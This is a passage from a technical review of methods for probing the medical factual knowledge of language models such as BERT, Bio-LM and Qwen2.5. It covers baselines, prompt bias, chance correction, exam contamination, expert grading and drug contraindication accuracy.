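OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on the predictable facts and 8.7 points on the others. The 8.7-point gain is the better estimate of what it drew out of BERT, although Zhong and colleagues warn that their classifiers may have missed some predictable facts. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, adds that some improved prompts may work because they resemble sentences in the model's original training text. Improvements of that kind would come from knowledge already in the model.

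It remains unclear whether OptiPrompt retrieves medical facts stored in Bio-LM or learns the answers from its training triples. Sung and colleagues limited how often any one answer could occur in BioLAMA, which reduces the gain from always giving the most common one, but they report no run of OptiPrompt on a randomised Bio-LM. Their sample answers give some reason to suspect that it learns from the triples. For the UMLS relation between a disease and its molecular abnormality, Bio-LM's Acc@1 was 0.00% with the written prompt and 10.85% with OptiPrompt. In the published examples, its first answer was "TP53 Gene Inactivation" for a lung cancer and a liver cancer, and "TP53 Inactivation" for a brain tumour and a testicular tumour. Loss of TP53 is common in many cancers, so this answer will often be right, and the tuned vectors could have picked it up, including the spelling, from the training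 triples.

### Ranking a fixed list of names

A tester can avoid the problems of filling blanks freely by giving the model a list of candidate names and asking which one fits best. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, scored a candidate *e* made of the pieces *e*₁, …, *e_l* by putting *l* blanks into the prompt and computing

score(*e*) = (1/*l*) Σ_*i* log P(blank *i* = *e_i* | prompt with *l* blanks)

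BERT splits naloxone into four pieces, so the tester scores it using a prompt with four blanks. The program takes the probability of *na* in the first blank, *lo* in the second, *xon* in the third and *e* in the fourth, and averages the logarithms. Rayeed and colleagues used the same kind of average to score the options of their multiple-choice questions, but here the masked model predicts each piece with the other three still hidden.

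Kassner and colleagues tested multilingual BERT in 53 languages with answers of several word pieces. Its accuracy averaged 17% when it chose from a list of candidates and 3% when it filled the blank freely. One reason for the gap is that a list rules out answers of the wrong type. After "[X] was born in", multilingual BERT tends to produce a year, which it cannot do when every candidate is a city.

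The tester, however, supplies the candidate answers. Kassner and colleagues took them from the correct answers to all the questions about the same relation, so the method amounts to a long multiple-choice question. Meng and colleagues found that the method's accuracy dropped sharply when the model had to choose from all the names in the test instead of only those that suited the relation. On MedLAMA, BioBERT ranked a correct answer first for 0.28% of questions and among the first ten for 3.03%.

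### Contrastive-Probe

Meng and colleagues attributed such scores to the method as much as to the models, and proposed Contrastive-Probe, which replaces word prediction with vector comparison. The model turns the question and every candidate answer into vectors, and the method returns the candidates whose vectors are closest to the question's.

An untreated masked model is poorly suited to this, because nothing in its training required a sentence with a gap to have a vector similar to that of the missing text. A short round of further training supplies that. The program takes 10,000 random sentences from the kind of text the model was originally trained on, such as PubMed abstracts, and cuts off the second half of each one. "Social-distancing largely reduces coronavirus infections" becomes "Social-distancing largely", followed by a blank, and "reduces coronavirus infections" becomes its answer.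 From a batch of such questions and answers, the model has to find the right partner for each. The training minimises a loss called InfoNCE:

L = −Σ_*i* log [ exp(cos(f(*x_i*), f(*x_p*))/τ) / Σ_*j* exp(cos(f(*x_i*), f(*x_j*))/τ) ]

Here f(*x*) is the vector the model produces for text *x*, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The text *x_p* is the true partner of *x_i*, and the sum over *j* runs over the questions and answers in the batch. The loss is small when each text lies close to its partner and far from everything else. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in cosine count. At 0.03, the value Meng and colleagues chose, a candidate whose cosine is higher by 0.1 gets about 28 times the weight.

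The training takes less than a minute on two graphics cards. To look up a fact, the tester enters a prompt with a blank, such as "Entecavir may prevent ___", and the program searches all the candidate names for those whose vectors are closest to the prompt's. The recorded answer in this example is hepatitis B. Each name has a single vector no matter how many pieces it contains, so the prompt needs only one blank.

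The gain on MedLAMA was large. These are the results for BioBERT:

| Method | Acc@1 | Acc@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Filling blanks by confidence | 0.17 | not reported |
| Filling blanks left to right, then revising | 0.11 | not reported |
| Ranking the list by average probability | 0.28 | 3.03 |
| Contrastive-Probe | 3.28 | 15.46 |

The method trains on ordinary sentences and uses no medical triples, so it cannot learn from triples which answers are common, as OptiPrompt can. Although training changes the model's parameters, the new sentences are unlikely to have supplied the facts, because Meng and colleagues got similar results with sentences from Wikipedia. The method also works on models such as PubMedBERT, whose developers never released the word-predicting layer that blank-filling methods need.

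Contrastive-Probe lowered BioBERT's scores on BioLAMA. On the CTD facts, BioBERT reached 0.42% at Acc@1 and 3.25% at Acc@5 with written prompts and blank filling, but only 0.20% and 0.99% with Contrastive-Probe. Its Acc@5 fell from 11.20% to 4.51% on the Wikidata facts and barely changed on the UMLS facts. Bio-LM's scores also fell on all three sources.

Meng and colleagues do not explain the reversal. It may come from the wording, since Sung and colleagues had kept the sentences that scored best with blank filling, and nobody had selected MedLAMA's sentences this way. The advantage depends on the test, which is a reason not to treat either score as a measurement of BioBERT itself.

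The results also vary from run to run. Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten different random sets of sentences. BioBERT's Acc@10 averaged 15.46 with a standard deviation of 0.93 points, and SciBERT's averaged 18.11 with a standard deviation of 1.95, so a single run could easily rank two similar models in the wrong order.

Accuracy rises and then falls during training, peaking at different points for different models and relations. Meng and colleagues stopped every model after 200 steps and acknowledged that choosing a fair stopping point would require a separate set of questions, which MedLAMA does not have. They also tried several learning rates, temperatures and sentence cuts and kept the best settings. Choices like these can fit a method to a test even if it trains on none of the test triples.

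Searching by similarity can also fail, because a name can resemble the question without answering it. Meng and colleagues asked what a patient with refractory monomorphic post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder, an overgrowth of immune cells after a transplant, may have. UMLS lists swollen lymph nodes, disease outside the lymph nodes and an aggressive course. PubMedBERT's first three answers under Contrastive-Probe were "early post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder", "lymphoproliferative disorder following transplantation" and the polymorphic form of the disorder. Only the fourth, "aggressive clinical course", matched the list.

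### Adding clinical notes to the prompt

All these methods give the model no information about the subject beyond its name. Researchers have also put a passage of text before the prompt. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues found in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) that retrieved passages improved BERT's answers to general questions so much that it rivalled a system trained to find answers in text. Cao and colleagues replied that passages help mainly when they contain the answer or let the model reconstruct it. Two medical studies from 2022 tried to distinguish between facts a model copies from the passage and facts it learned in training.

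In *Extracting Biomedical Factual Knowledge Using Pretrained Language Model*, Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022) worked with pairs of diseases and symptoms. They searched 18,867 notes from a Massachusetts hospital and found 7,358, covering 240 diseases, in which the doctor's assessment named only the disease in question and the patient's account mentioned the symptom. They split each account into segments containing one symptom each, put the segment with the target symptom before the prompt, and then added the neighbouring segments one at a time until there were seven.

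| Model | Prompt alone (Acc@1 / Acc@5) | With the target's segment | Average over all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.3 / 16.1 | 10.8 / 22.6 | 6.9 / 19.8 |
| BioBERT | 10.0 / 28.9 | 22.8 / 51.7 | 12.4 / 38.2 |
| Bio-LM | 13.4 / 28.1 | 21.3 / 44.7 | 11.9 / 32.4 |

The scores in the middle column are hard to interpret as knowledge, because the added text always contains a correct answer and no other symptom. Most of the gain disappears with longer passages, which also contain symptoms that do not belong to the disease. With these passages, Bio-LM's Acc@1 fell below its score without any note.

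Yao and colleagues therefore measured how each new segment changed the ranking of symptoms, counting only the top 25 places. With BioBERT, a newly mentioned symptom climbed by 12.7 places on average if it belonged to the disease and by 6.1 places if it did not. The rise in both kinds shows that the model copies, but copying alone cannot explain why correct symptoms rose twice as far. The model also misread the notes. When a note recorded that the patient "does not have any fevers", fever dropped from the top of the list to rank 5, although fever is a symptom of the infectious disease in question.

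The later study turned these movements into a metric. In *Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing*, Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022) varied the text around each question, using passages from intensive-care notes, research articles and outpatient notes that none of the models had been trained on. They also made artificial versions that kept only the symptom names, in the original order, sorted or shuffled. This variation, called "context variance", makes the result depend less on a single wording.

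One of their examples concerns nasal polyps, with discoloured nasal discharge as the target symptom. With four segments of a clinical note in front of the prompt, the discharge ranked second. After a fifth segment was added that mentioned nasal stuffiness, another true symptom, stuffiness rose from 20th place to second and the discharge rose to first. Heartburn and "sick feeling", which are unrelated to polyps, dropped in the ranking.

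The metric tracks whether the target moves each time the text gains another correct symptom. A case counts as "understand" if the target moves up, "confuse" if it stays put, and "misunderstand" if it moves down. The model's score is the share of cases in each category. Yao and colleagues preferred this to accuracy because every passage contains the target. Once they added passages, every version of Bio-LM they tested reached 90% to 92% at Acc@5, so accuracy no longer distinguished them. BioBERT's Acc@5 rose from 63.9% to 88.1%, while its score on the new metric was 33% understand, 43% confuse and 24% misunderstand.

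A second set of passages, each built around a wrong symptom from the same text, tested for copying. With all the questions pooled, BioBERT's "understand" share was 32% for the true targets and 10% for the wrong ones. For one version of BlueBERT, another BERT model trained on medical text, the shares were 41% and 2.5%. A model that only copied would have had similar shares for both, so this is good evidence that the models hold some associations between diseases and symptoms.

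The labels overstate what the metric measures, though. The target can move down because another correct symptom has overtaken it, and the same group's earlier study called this outcome reasonable. "Misunderstand" therefore includes some cases in which the model made no error. For most models the largest share is "confuse", where the target did not move at all. A model that correctly sorts the symptoms in a note may still be unable to name them when a user asks without providing a note.

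### Why these scores are lower bounds

A correct answer is evidence that a model holds a fact, but a model that answers wrongly may still give the right answer when asked another way. Multilingual BERT shows this most clearly, because a tester can ask the same model the same question in many languages. Jiang and colleagues found that half of the facts it got right in at least one language came out in only one. Kassner and colleagues raised its accuracy on LAMA from 35.0%, with English prompts, to 41.1% by taking the answer on which most languages agreed. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) makes the same point about the wording of a prompt.

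Tests probably miss more of what a model has learned in medicine than in other fields. Yao and colleagues argue in their later study that a common fact appears in many different sentences in the training text, so many prompts will retrieve it, while a rare fact may be retrieved only by a prompt close to the few sentences that stated it. Relations with many correct answers are also hard to test. UMLS lists 474 symptoms for asthma, and since the model's probabilities must sum to one, a rare symptom cannot reach the top five while common ones occupy those places. Databases also omit true facts. A cell biologist who checked 150 of PubMedBERT's answers to MedLAMA questions accepted 33, while UMLS contained only 13.

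A score is a lower bound on the facts a model holds only to the extent that the correct answers come from the model. Zhong and colleagues raised this problem about their own method, OptiPrompt, because it scored 19.9% on a randomised BERT, which holds no facts. Passages that contain the answer and lucky guesses also inflate scores. Once these are excluded, better methods can still raise the lower bound. Meng and colleagues expected that combining Contrastive-Probe with learned prompts would raise it further, but left that to later work. Bio-LM may therefore hold many more of BioLAMA's facts than the 18.51% at Acc@5 suggests, though a doctor who typed in an ordinary question would not get them.

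## Telling knowledge from guessing, and missed answers from wrong ones

The score from a probing test can be too high because the model guessed some answers correctly, or too low because the database lacks some of the correct answers the model gave. Both errors can affect the same score, so testers need to work out what guessing alone would score and have a subject expert review the answers the test rejected.

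### The majority baseline

The simplest way to guess is to give the most common answer to every question about a relation. The score from doing this is called the majority baseline. If "pain" is the most common answer in a symptom test and is correct for 12% of the diseases, the baseline is 12%, and a program can reach it without reading the disease names.

Sung and colleagues calculated this baseline for each source in BioLAMA. The table compares it with the Acc@1 scores of their three models with OptiPrompt and of BEST, a search tool that looks up keywords in PubMed and returns the names of drugs, genes and diseases.

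| BioLAMA source | Majority baseline | BERT | BioBERT | Bio-LM | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTD | 11.13 | 3.56 | 4.82 | 2.99 | 5.06 |
| UMLS | 9.67 | 1.44 | 5.08 | 8.25 | 3.53 |
| Wikidata | 5.76 | 3.29 | 4.21 | 10.60 | 7.03 |
| Average | 8.85 | 2.76 | 4.70 | 7.28 | 5.21 |

Bio-LM, the best of the three models, beat the baseline only on Wikidata. Averaged over the sources, its first answer was correct for 7.28% of questions, compared with 8.85% for the baseline, which ignored the subject of each question.

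The headline score of 18.51% is an Acc@5, so it should be compared with the score from always giving the five most common answers, which is a higher baseline than giving only the most common one. Sung and colleagues do not report this baseline, but it can be roughly estimated because their cap on common answers left the top five in each relation about equally frequent. If each of the five is correct for about 10% of the UMLS questions and no question accepts two of them, giving all five would score close to 50%. Many questions accept several answers, so the real baseline is lower, but it is probably still above the 20.19% that Bio-LM reached on UMLS.

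A model that scores below the baseline may still know some of the facts. BEST also scored below the baseline on CTD and UMLS, although BEST searches the papers in which many of these facts appear. The baseline has an advantage over a model with a hand-written prompt, because whoever calculates it has already seen which answers are common. OptiPrompt removes most of that advantage by learning from 40% of the triples. A model can also be more useful than the baseline despite a lower score, for example if it names the right drug for 8% of diseases, with a different drug each time, while the baseline names one common drug and is right for 10%.

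Beating the baseline is also weak evidence of knowledge, because a model can do so by combining many common guesses with a few facts. It is more informative to measure accuracy on questions where the most common answer is wrong. Zhong and colleagues came close to this by separating the general facts that a simple classifier could predict from those it could not. No such breakdown exists for BioLAMA, and Sung and colleagues report the baseline only as an average for each source, so readers cannot tell which relations Bio-LM answered better than a constant guess.

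### Prompt bias

Bio-LM's highest Acc@1 on any relation in BioLAMA was 27.71%, for the symptoms of diseases in UMLS. Its answers for four of those diseases suggest where some of that score came from:

| Disease | First five answers |
|---|---|
| Pituicytoma (a tumour near the pituitary gland) | headache, headaches, pain, bone pain, pain and bleeding |
| Intravascular fasciitis (a benign growth in a blood vessel) | pain, pain and swelling, swelling and pain, swelling, edema |
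| Microfollicular adenoma (a benign thyroid tumour) | headache, epistaxis, pruritus, itching, flushing |
| Parosteal osteosarcoma (a bone cancer) | pain, bone pain, pain and swelling, swelling and pain, pain and bleeding |

Every list begins with "headache" or "pain". Headache is a reasonable answer for a tumour inside the skull, and pain for a bone cancer, but headache is not a typical sign of a benign thyroid tumour. The lists are so alike that a reader cannot tell whether the correct answers depended on the disease. Bio-LM also repeated an answer when the question was which protein a chemical makes more active. Its first answer was ESR1, an oestrogen receptor, for two insecticides (dieldrin and isofenphos), a laboratory reagent (dithiothreitol) and a blue dye (indigo carmine).

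To measure this tendency, Sung and colleagues adapted an idea from Cao and colleagues, who had hidden the subjects of questions about general facts. For each relation they collected two sets of numbers. One is the share of questions for which each answer came first when the subject was visible. The other is the probability that the model gave to each answer when a blank replaced the subject, as in "The treatment for ___ is". Prompt bias is the Pearson correlation between the two:

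r = Σ_*i* (*p_i* − *p̄*)(*q_i* − *q̄*) / √[ Σ_*i* (*p_i* − *p̄*)² × Σ_*i* (*q_i* − *q̄*)² ]

Here *p_i* is the share of questions for which answer *i* ranks first, *q_i* is the probability of answer *i* with the subject hidden, and *p̄* and *q̄* are the averages over all answers. A value of 1 means the two sets of values rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The following example uses invented numbers. Two models answered questions about symptoms, and both give the same probabilities when the subject is hidden.

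| Answer | Subject hidden (both models) | Model A, first answers | Model B, first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| fever | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| headache | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| cough | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| rash | 0% | 10% | 20% |

Each column averages 20%. With the subject hidden, the answers differ from that average by +30, 0, 0, −10 and −20 points. For model A the differences are +20, +10, −10, −10 and −10. The products of the paired differences add up to 600 + 0 + 0 + 100 + 200 = 900. The squared differences add up to 1,400 for the hidden subject and 800 for model A, and the square root of 1,400 × 800 is about 1,058. Model A's prompt bias is therefore 900/1,058, or 0.85, which means it answers much as it would if it could not see the disease. For model B the differences are 0, −10, +10, 0 and 0, so every product is zero and the prompt bias is zero.

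BERT, BioBERT and Bio-LM all had correlations above 0.6, higher than the search tool's, and BERT's was the highest. BERT's scores also varied least when Sung and colleagues replaced the subjects with synonyms, but this isn't necessarily a strength, because a model that makes little use of a name can also be unaffected by a change to it. Sung and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet biomedical knowledge bases, and that better models and better ways of probing them might both be necessary.

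A high prompt bias is not always a fault, however. Suppose pain really is the leading symptom of 40% of diseases. A model that knew every disease perfectly would answer "pain" 40% of the time, and its best guess with the subject hidden would also put "pain" at 40%, giving it a prompt bias of 1. The measure compares totals and ignores which disease received which answer, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. For the models in BioLAMA, both measures suggest guessing. The benchmark limits how often common answers appear, which makes repeating them harder to justify, and accuracy was low.

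### Correcting multiple-choice scores for chance

In a multiple-choice test, blind guessing has a known rate of success, which is 20% with five options. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses blindly on the others, with a chance *c* of being right each time. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

In *CLADE*, Rayeed and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small general model with half a billion parameters. For drug facts that the drug's Wikipedia article does not state by name, the model picked the right disease out of five 25.1% of the time. The formula gives (0.251 − 0.200)/(1 − 0.200), or about 6.4%, so roughly three out of four correct answers were lucky guesses. The sample had about 1,600 facts, so sampling error alone could put the true corrected figure between about 4% and 9%.

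The correction also changes comparisons, because lucky guesses make good and bad results look more alike. The larger Qwen2.5-7B was right on 65.7% of the facts for which the article names the disease, and on 32.0% of those for which it names neither the disease nor its broader family, a ratio of about two to one. Corrected for chance, the scores are 57% and 15%, a ratio of almost four to one.

The formula corrects only for blind guessing. It treats every answer as either known or guessed at random from all the options, but models often have partial knowledge. If a model can rule out two of the five options and guesses among the other three, it will be right a third of the time on such questions, and the formula will put the share of known facts at 17%.

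Guessing the most popular answer works better than guessing at random. Rayeed and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B choose from lists of related diseases for 410 drug facts, and it was right for 35.9% of them. On the same lists, a rule that ignored the drug and always picked the disease with the most PubMed abstracts was right for 46.8%. This rule is a version of the majority baseline, and Bio-LM had also scored below a constant answer five years earlier. Subtracting a fixed percentage from a model's score cannot reveal this problem, so testers have to run the popularity rule on the same questions and compare the results.

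Tests that allow a model to decline need a small change to the formula. A blind guess among *n* options produces *n* − 1 wrong answers for each lucky one, so the number of wrong answers indicates how many of the correct ones were luck:

*k* = correct − wrong / (*n* − 1)

When the model never declines, this gives the same result as the earlier formula. *CLADE* includes 160 questions with five closely related diseases, a sixth option for declining, and a drug whose article does not mention the answer. Without any passage to read, three models of similar size had these results, and the last column applies the formula:

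| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 37.5% | 51.2% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 26.2% | 47.5% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0% | 15.6% | 59.4% | 21.1% |

OLMo 2 leads Qwen2.5 by 12.5 points in raw accuracy. After the correction, the lead is under 4 points, which is too small to be strong evidence of a difference with 160 questions. Most of the difference in the raw scores comes from OLMo 2 guessing more often.

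### Exam questions that a model may have seen before

Scores on medical exams can also be too high because a model may have seen the questions and answers during training, as the standard question sets are public and widely copied online. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for signs of this in twelve models from six developers, run in September 2026. They used 2,576 questions from a US licensing exam (MedQA-USMLE), Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA) and a bank of practice cases (MedBullets).

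Each model received only the answer options and had to write the question that belonged to them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked whether the result tested the same knowledge as the original question. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, 9.3%.

The other results fit poorly with the idea that the exam scores come mainly from memory, even though one question in four seems like a lot of memorised material. The models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on those they could not. This 7.4-point gap may exist because an easy question is easier both to answer and to guess from its options. For every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not rebuild, at 56% to 71% of the whole set. When the larger of two models from the same developer was right and the smaller one wrong,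 the larger model was less able than usual to rebuild the question.

Nananukul and Kejriwal then had two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 of the accepted reconstructions. Both rated 107 as something a person could infer from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail of the original in any of them. The researchers also gave each model the first half of each of 180 questions to complete. Naming the exam set in the prompt made almost no difference to how closely the completions matched the real text (ROUGE-L of 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without, scaled to 100). Only 10 out of 2,160 completions were near-verbatim with the name, and 4 without.

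These checks make large-scale copying of exam text unlikely. They are less able to rule out that a model has learned to link a question's key terms to its answer without memorizing the wording. The model would then contain the fact, which is useful to someone who wants a knowledge base. But the score would still be misleading, because facts that appear in online exam questions are probably easier for a model than the thousands of facts that no examiner has asked about.

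Some benchmarks use only new questions. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) builds its questions from recent biology papers and dates each by its entry into PubMed, which is closer to when the paper became public than the printed publication date. This suits a test of whether models can work out new findings, but no model can remember a fact published after its training ended, so a memory test needs new questions about old facts. A tester can get roughly that by generating questions from a database such as PrimeKG. The questions in BioLAMA and MedLAMA were new in 2021, but both benchmarks have been public since then, so later models may have seen them in training.

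The answer options inflated the exam scores far more than memorisation appeared to. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and had the models write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this drop, since correcting for chance with four options lowers 82.3% to 76.4%, which is still more than 25 points above the score without options. On MedMCQA, whose single-fact questions are the closest to a database lookup, the average fell from 76.3% to 40.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 83.8% to 52.1%.

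The figures without options are probably somewhat too low, because some questions cannot be answered without seeing the options. One MedMCQA question, for example, asks for "the true statement" about a baby tooth. For most questions, though, the gap between the figures with and without options shows how often a model can recognise an answer that it does not produce unaided.

### Correct answers that the database lacks

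Meng and colleagues checked whether MedLAMA makes the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. They drew 15 questions, took PubMedBERT's top ten answers to each under Contrastive-Probe, and asked a senior PhD graduate in cell biology to rate all 150 on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (a perfect answer). UMLS contained 13 of the 150 answers. The expert gave a 5 to 20 others, so Meng and colleagues count 33 acceptable answers (22%) instead of 13 (8.67%).

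The paper reports both percentages as Acc@10, but Acc@10 is a share of questions, so with 15 questions it must be a multiple of one fifteenth. The 8.67% and 22% are shares of individual answers, so neither is comparable with the 24.31% Acc@10 that PubMedBERT scored on all of MedLAMA.

The total of 33 is also a little generous. The expert gave only a 3, meaning related but not correct, to three answers that UMLS lists. If those three were among the 13, the expert fully accepted 30 answers, or 20%. The general form of the correction is

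corrected share = *s* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*) × *m*

where *s* is the share of answers that the database accepts, *f* is the fraction of those that an expert rejects, and *m* is the fraction of the database's rejections that the expert accepts. Here *s* is 13/150 and *m* is 20/137. With *f* at zero the result is 22%, and with *f* at 3/13 it is 20%. When scores are low, as they are on MedLAMA, nearly all the uncertainty lies in *m*, so an expert's time is best spent on the rejected answers.

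In some of the published examples, the test marked a clearly correct answer wrong. For the blood-pressure drug moexipril, UMLS lists hypertension, heart failure, diabetic kidney disease and a weakened left ventricle. PubMedBERT's first answer was "essential hypertension", the most common form of high blood pressure. The expert accepted it, but the test marked it wrong because the name differs from the one in UMLS.

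Others are harder to justify. Meng and colleagues asked which gene encodes the protein tuberin. The answer is TSC2, but the expert also accepted "Tuberin". On the question about the post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder, the expert accepted seven answers, of which UMLS contains only "aggressive clinical course". The other six are names for the disorder, its relatives or the group it belongs to, and one of them is the disorder named in the question. A doctor looking up a disease's findings would not count its name as an answer. At least four of the six were among PubMedBERT's answers, and if all of them were, this one question supplied almost a third of the 20 extra acceptances. Without them, the share of acceptable answers would be 18%.

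That example shows why 15 questions cannot settle how much MedLAMA underestimates PubMedBERT. The 150 answers come in groups of ten, so one misunderstanding can affect a whole group and shift the total. Another 15 of the 19,000 questions could easily have produced a much higher or lower figure. With only one assessor, there is no way to measure how often assessors would disagree, and a cell biologist is better placed to judge genes than drugs. The check still shows that UMLS omits some correct answers, because one good example is enough for that. To support the claim that the true score is two and a half times the measured one, a study would need several hundred questions, at least two assessors for each relation, and UMLS answers mixed in so that the assessors could not tell which answers came from the model.

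The problem persists with newer databases and models. In *CLADE*, Rayeed and colleagues examined the answers scored as wrong when Qwen2.5-7B chose from lists of related diseases. Some were valid uses missing from PrimeKG, and they acknowledge that scoring against the graph understates accuracy. In most of the other cases, they say, the model chose a better-studied relative of the right disease. In their example, it chose ovarian carcinoma for the cancer drug carboplatin, while the recorded answer was a rare germ cell tumour of the ovary. Ovarian carcinoma is one of the main cancers that doctors treat with carboplatin, so this answer too was correct in practice.

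Exam answer keys also contain errors, although they have had far more scrutiny than most database entries. Nananukul and Kejriwal's study tested twelve models on 3,076 questions, including 500 on research abstracts. All twelve missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 107 questions, another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that every model had solved, without knowing which group a question belonged to. A second reviewer had instructions to defend the official answer. They judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107, 60 of the 445, and none of the 60 that every model had solved.

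Removing the 125 doubtful questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who uses such tests to choose between models, since the errors lower all the models' scores about equally. However, Claude Opus 5.5 is also a language model and may share mistakes with the twelve models in the study, and no clinician judged the 125 questions.

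### Expert evaluation, from 2024 to 2026

Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models, scientific knowledge and factuality*, tried to reduce the work of expert grading. They tested eleven models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on two tasks in antibiotic discovery: defining a chemical compound and determining how a compound and a fungus are related. They graded replies in three steps. People without special training could judge whether a reply was fluent and whether it responded to the prompt at all, so the experts had fewer replies to read and could concentrate on whether the content was true and specific.

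The newer models wrote more fluently than the older ones, but their factual accuracy was still low, and their answers were biased towards compounds and organisms that appear often in the literature. That bias resembles Bio-LM's preference for "pain" and the success of the popularity rule in *CLADE*. Wysocka and colleagues concluded that models were not fit to serve as biomedical knowledge bases when prompted without examples, although accuracy seemed to improve with specialisation, size and human feedback. The study covered models of 2023 and 2024 in one narrow field, and later models are much stronger.

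In two studies from 2026, a language model graded the answers and experts checked its grading. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* used a model to score each reply from 1 to 5 for agreement with a reference answer. Three experts also graded replies by hand, and a statistical test indicated that the model could stand in for a human grader. Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a veterinarian with training in pharmacology and pathology, who reviewed 50 of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on free-text exam answers and agreed with 49.

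Such checks make it practical to grade tens of thousands of written answers, too many for a panel of doctors. But the grader only judges whether a reply matches the reference answer, so its agreement with experts does little to show whether the reference is complete. A grader that followed UMLS faithfully would reject "essential hypertension" for moexipril unless it was told to accept more specific names. The veterinarian could also flag doubtful reference answers, and did so for two of the 50 questions.

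## Testing current generative models on each kind of medical fact

In one test, Qwen2.5-14B, a general generative model with 14 billion parameters, picked the right disease out of five for 37.6% of the drug facts, where random guessing would give 20%. It was right on 49.8% of indications, 35.8% of off-label uses (uses that doctors have adopted without formal approval) and 27.2% of contraindications. The average alone doesn't show that the model was less reliable on who must not take a drug than on what the drug treats.

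### Drug uses and contraindications

These figures come from *LABEL*, in which Rayeed and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on 600 facts of each kind from PrimeKG. The test was closed-book, so the models had to answer from memory. Each model chose between the right disease and four random ones by scoring each disease as the ending of a sentence about the drug.

| Model | Indications | Off-label uses | Contraindications |
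|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.5% | 28.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.7% | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.3% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 35.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.8% | 35.8% | 27.2% |

The largest model has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest. It scored 18.3 points higher on indications, where accuracy peaked at the 7B size, and 5.0 points higher on contraindications. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the smallest model's result on contraindications cannot be distinguished from guessing and the largest model's is a little better. Corrected for chance, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy was about 37% on indications and 9% on contraindications. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and 14 billion parameters is small by the standards of December 2026, so accuracy on contraindications may not stay flat in much larger models.

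Rayeed and colleagues also ran a harder test on 450 indications and 406 contraindications, with closely related wrong options and a sixth option for declining to answer.

| Model | Indications correct | Contraindications correct | Contraindications wrong | Contraindications declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.0% | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 25.1% | 24.1% | 50.7% |
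| OLMo 2 7B | 56.0% | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 58.7% | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

All four models did better on indications than on contraindications, by 8 to 46 points. On contraindications, OLMo 2 almost always gave an answer, and about two in three of its answers were wrong, while Granite 3.1 declined two questions in three. OLMo 2 had the highest raw score there, but correcting for lucky guesses lowers it to 17.0%, slightly behind Qwen2.5-7B at 19.1%. Declining some questions did not make the remaining answers reliable. When Qwen2.5-7B answered, it was right 71.8% of the time on indications and 51.0% of the time on contraindications.

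The harder test is easier than the first in one respect, because it oversamples by design facts that appear in text about the drug. These made up 150 of the 406 contraindications. Qwen2.5-7B got 33.3% of them right, compared with 17.3% of the contraindications that the text did not mention. Its overall score would have been lower on a sample with the usual mix of facts.

### Why contraindications might be harder

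Rayeed and colleagues suspected that models know fewer contraindications because people write about them less. To check, they took 574 drugs with an English Wikipedia article, sampled three indications and three contraindications for each, and searched the article for each disease's name or an alternative name. They found 20.3% of the indications and 9.8% of the contraindications.

Famous drugs have long articles and obscure ones have short articles, so the fair comparison is between facts about the same drug. For each drug, let *a* be the number of its three indications that appear in the article and *b* the number that do not, and let *c* and *d* be the same counts for its contraindications. Since every drug supplies the same number of facts, the pooled odds ratio is

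OR = Σ (*a* × *d*) / Σ (*b* × *c*)

with both sums running over all the drugs. A drug with two indications and one contraindication in its article adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the top and 1 × 1 = 1 to the bottom. A drug whose article contains none of the six adds nothing to either, so it cannot tilt the result. A ratio of 1 would mean that both kinds of fact appear equally often.

The ratio for Wikipedia was 2.43. For PubMed abstracts it was 2.77, even though half of each drug's search budget went to papers about harm. Prescribing labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a ratio of 1.05 and contained 23.7% of the indications and 22.9% of the contraindications. Contraindications are therefore on record, but largely outside the kind of prose that Rayeed and colleagues assume dominates a model's training. Four annotators read 160 of the matching sentences and found that about nine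 in ten stated the relation in question.

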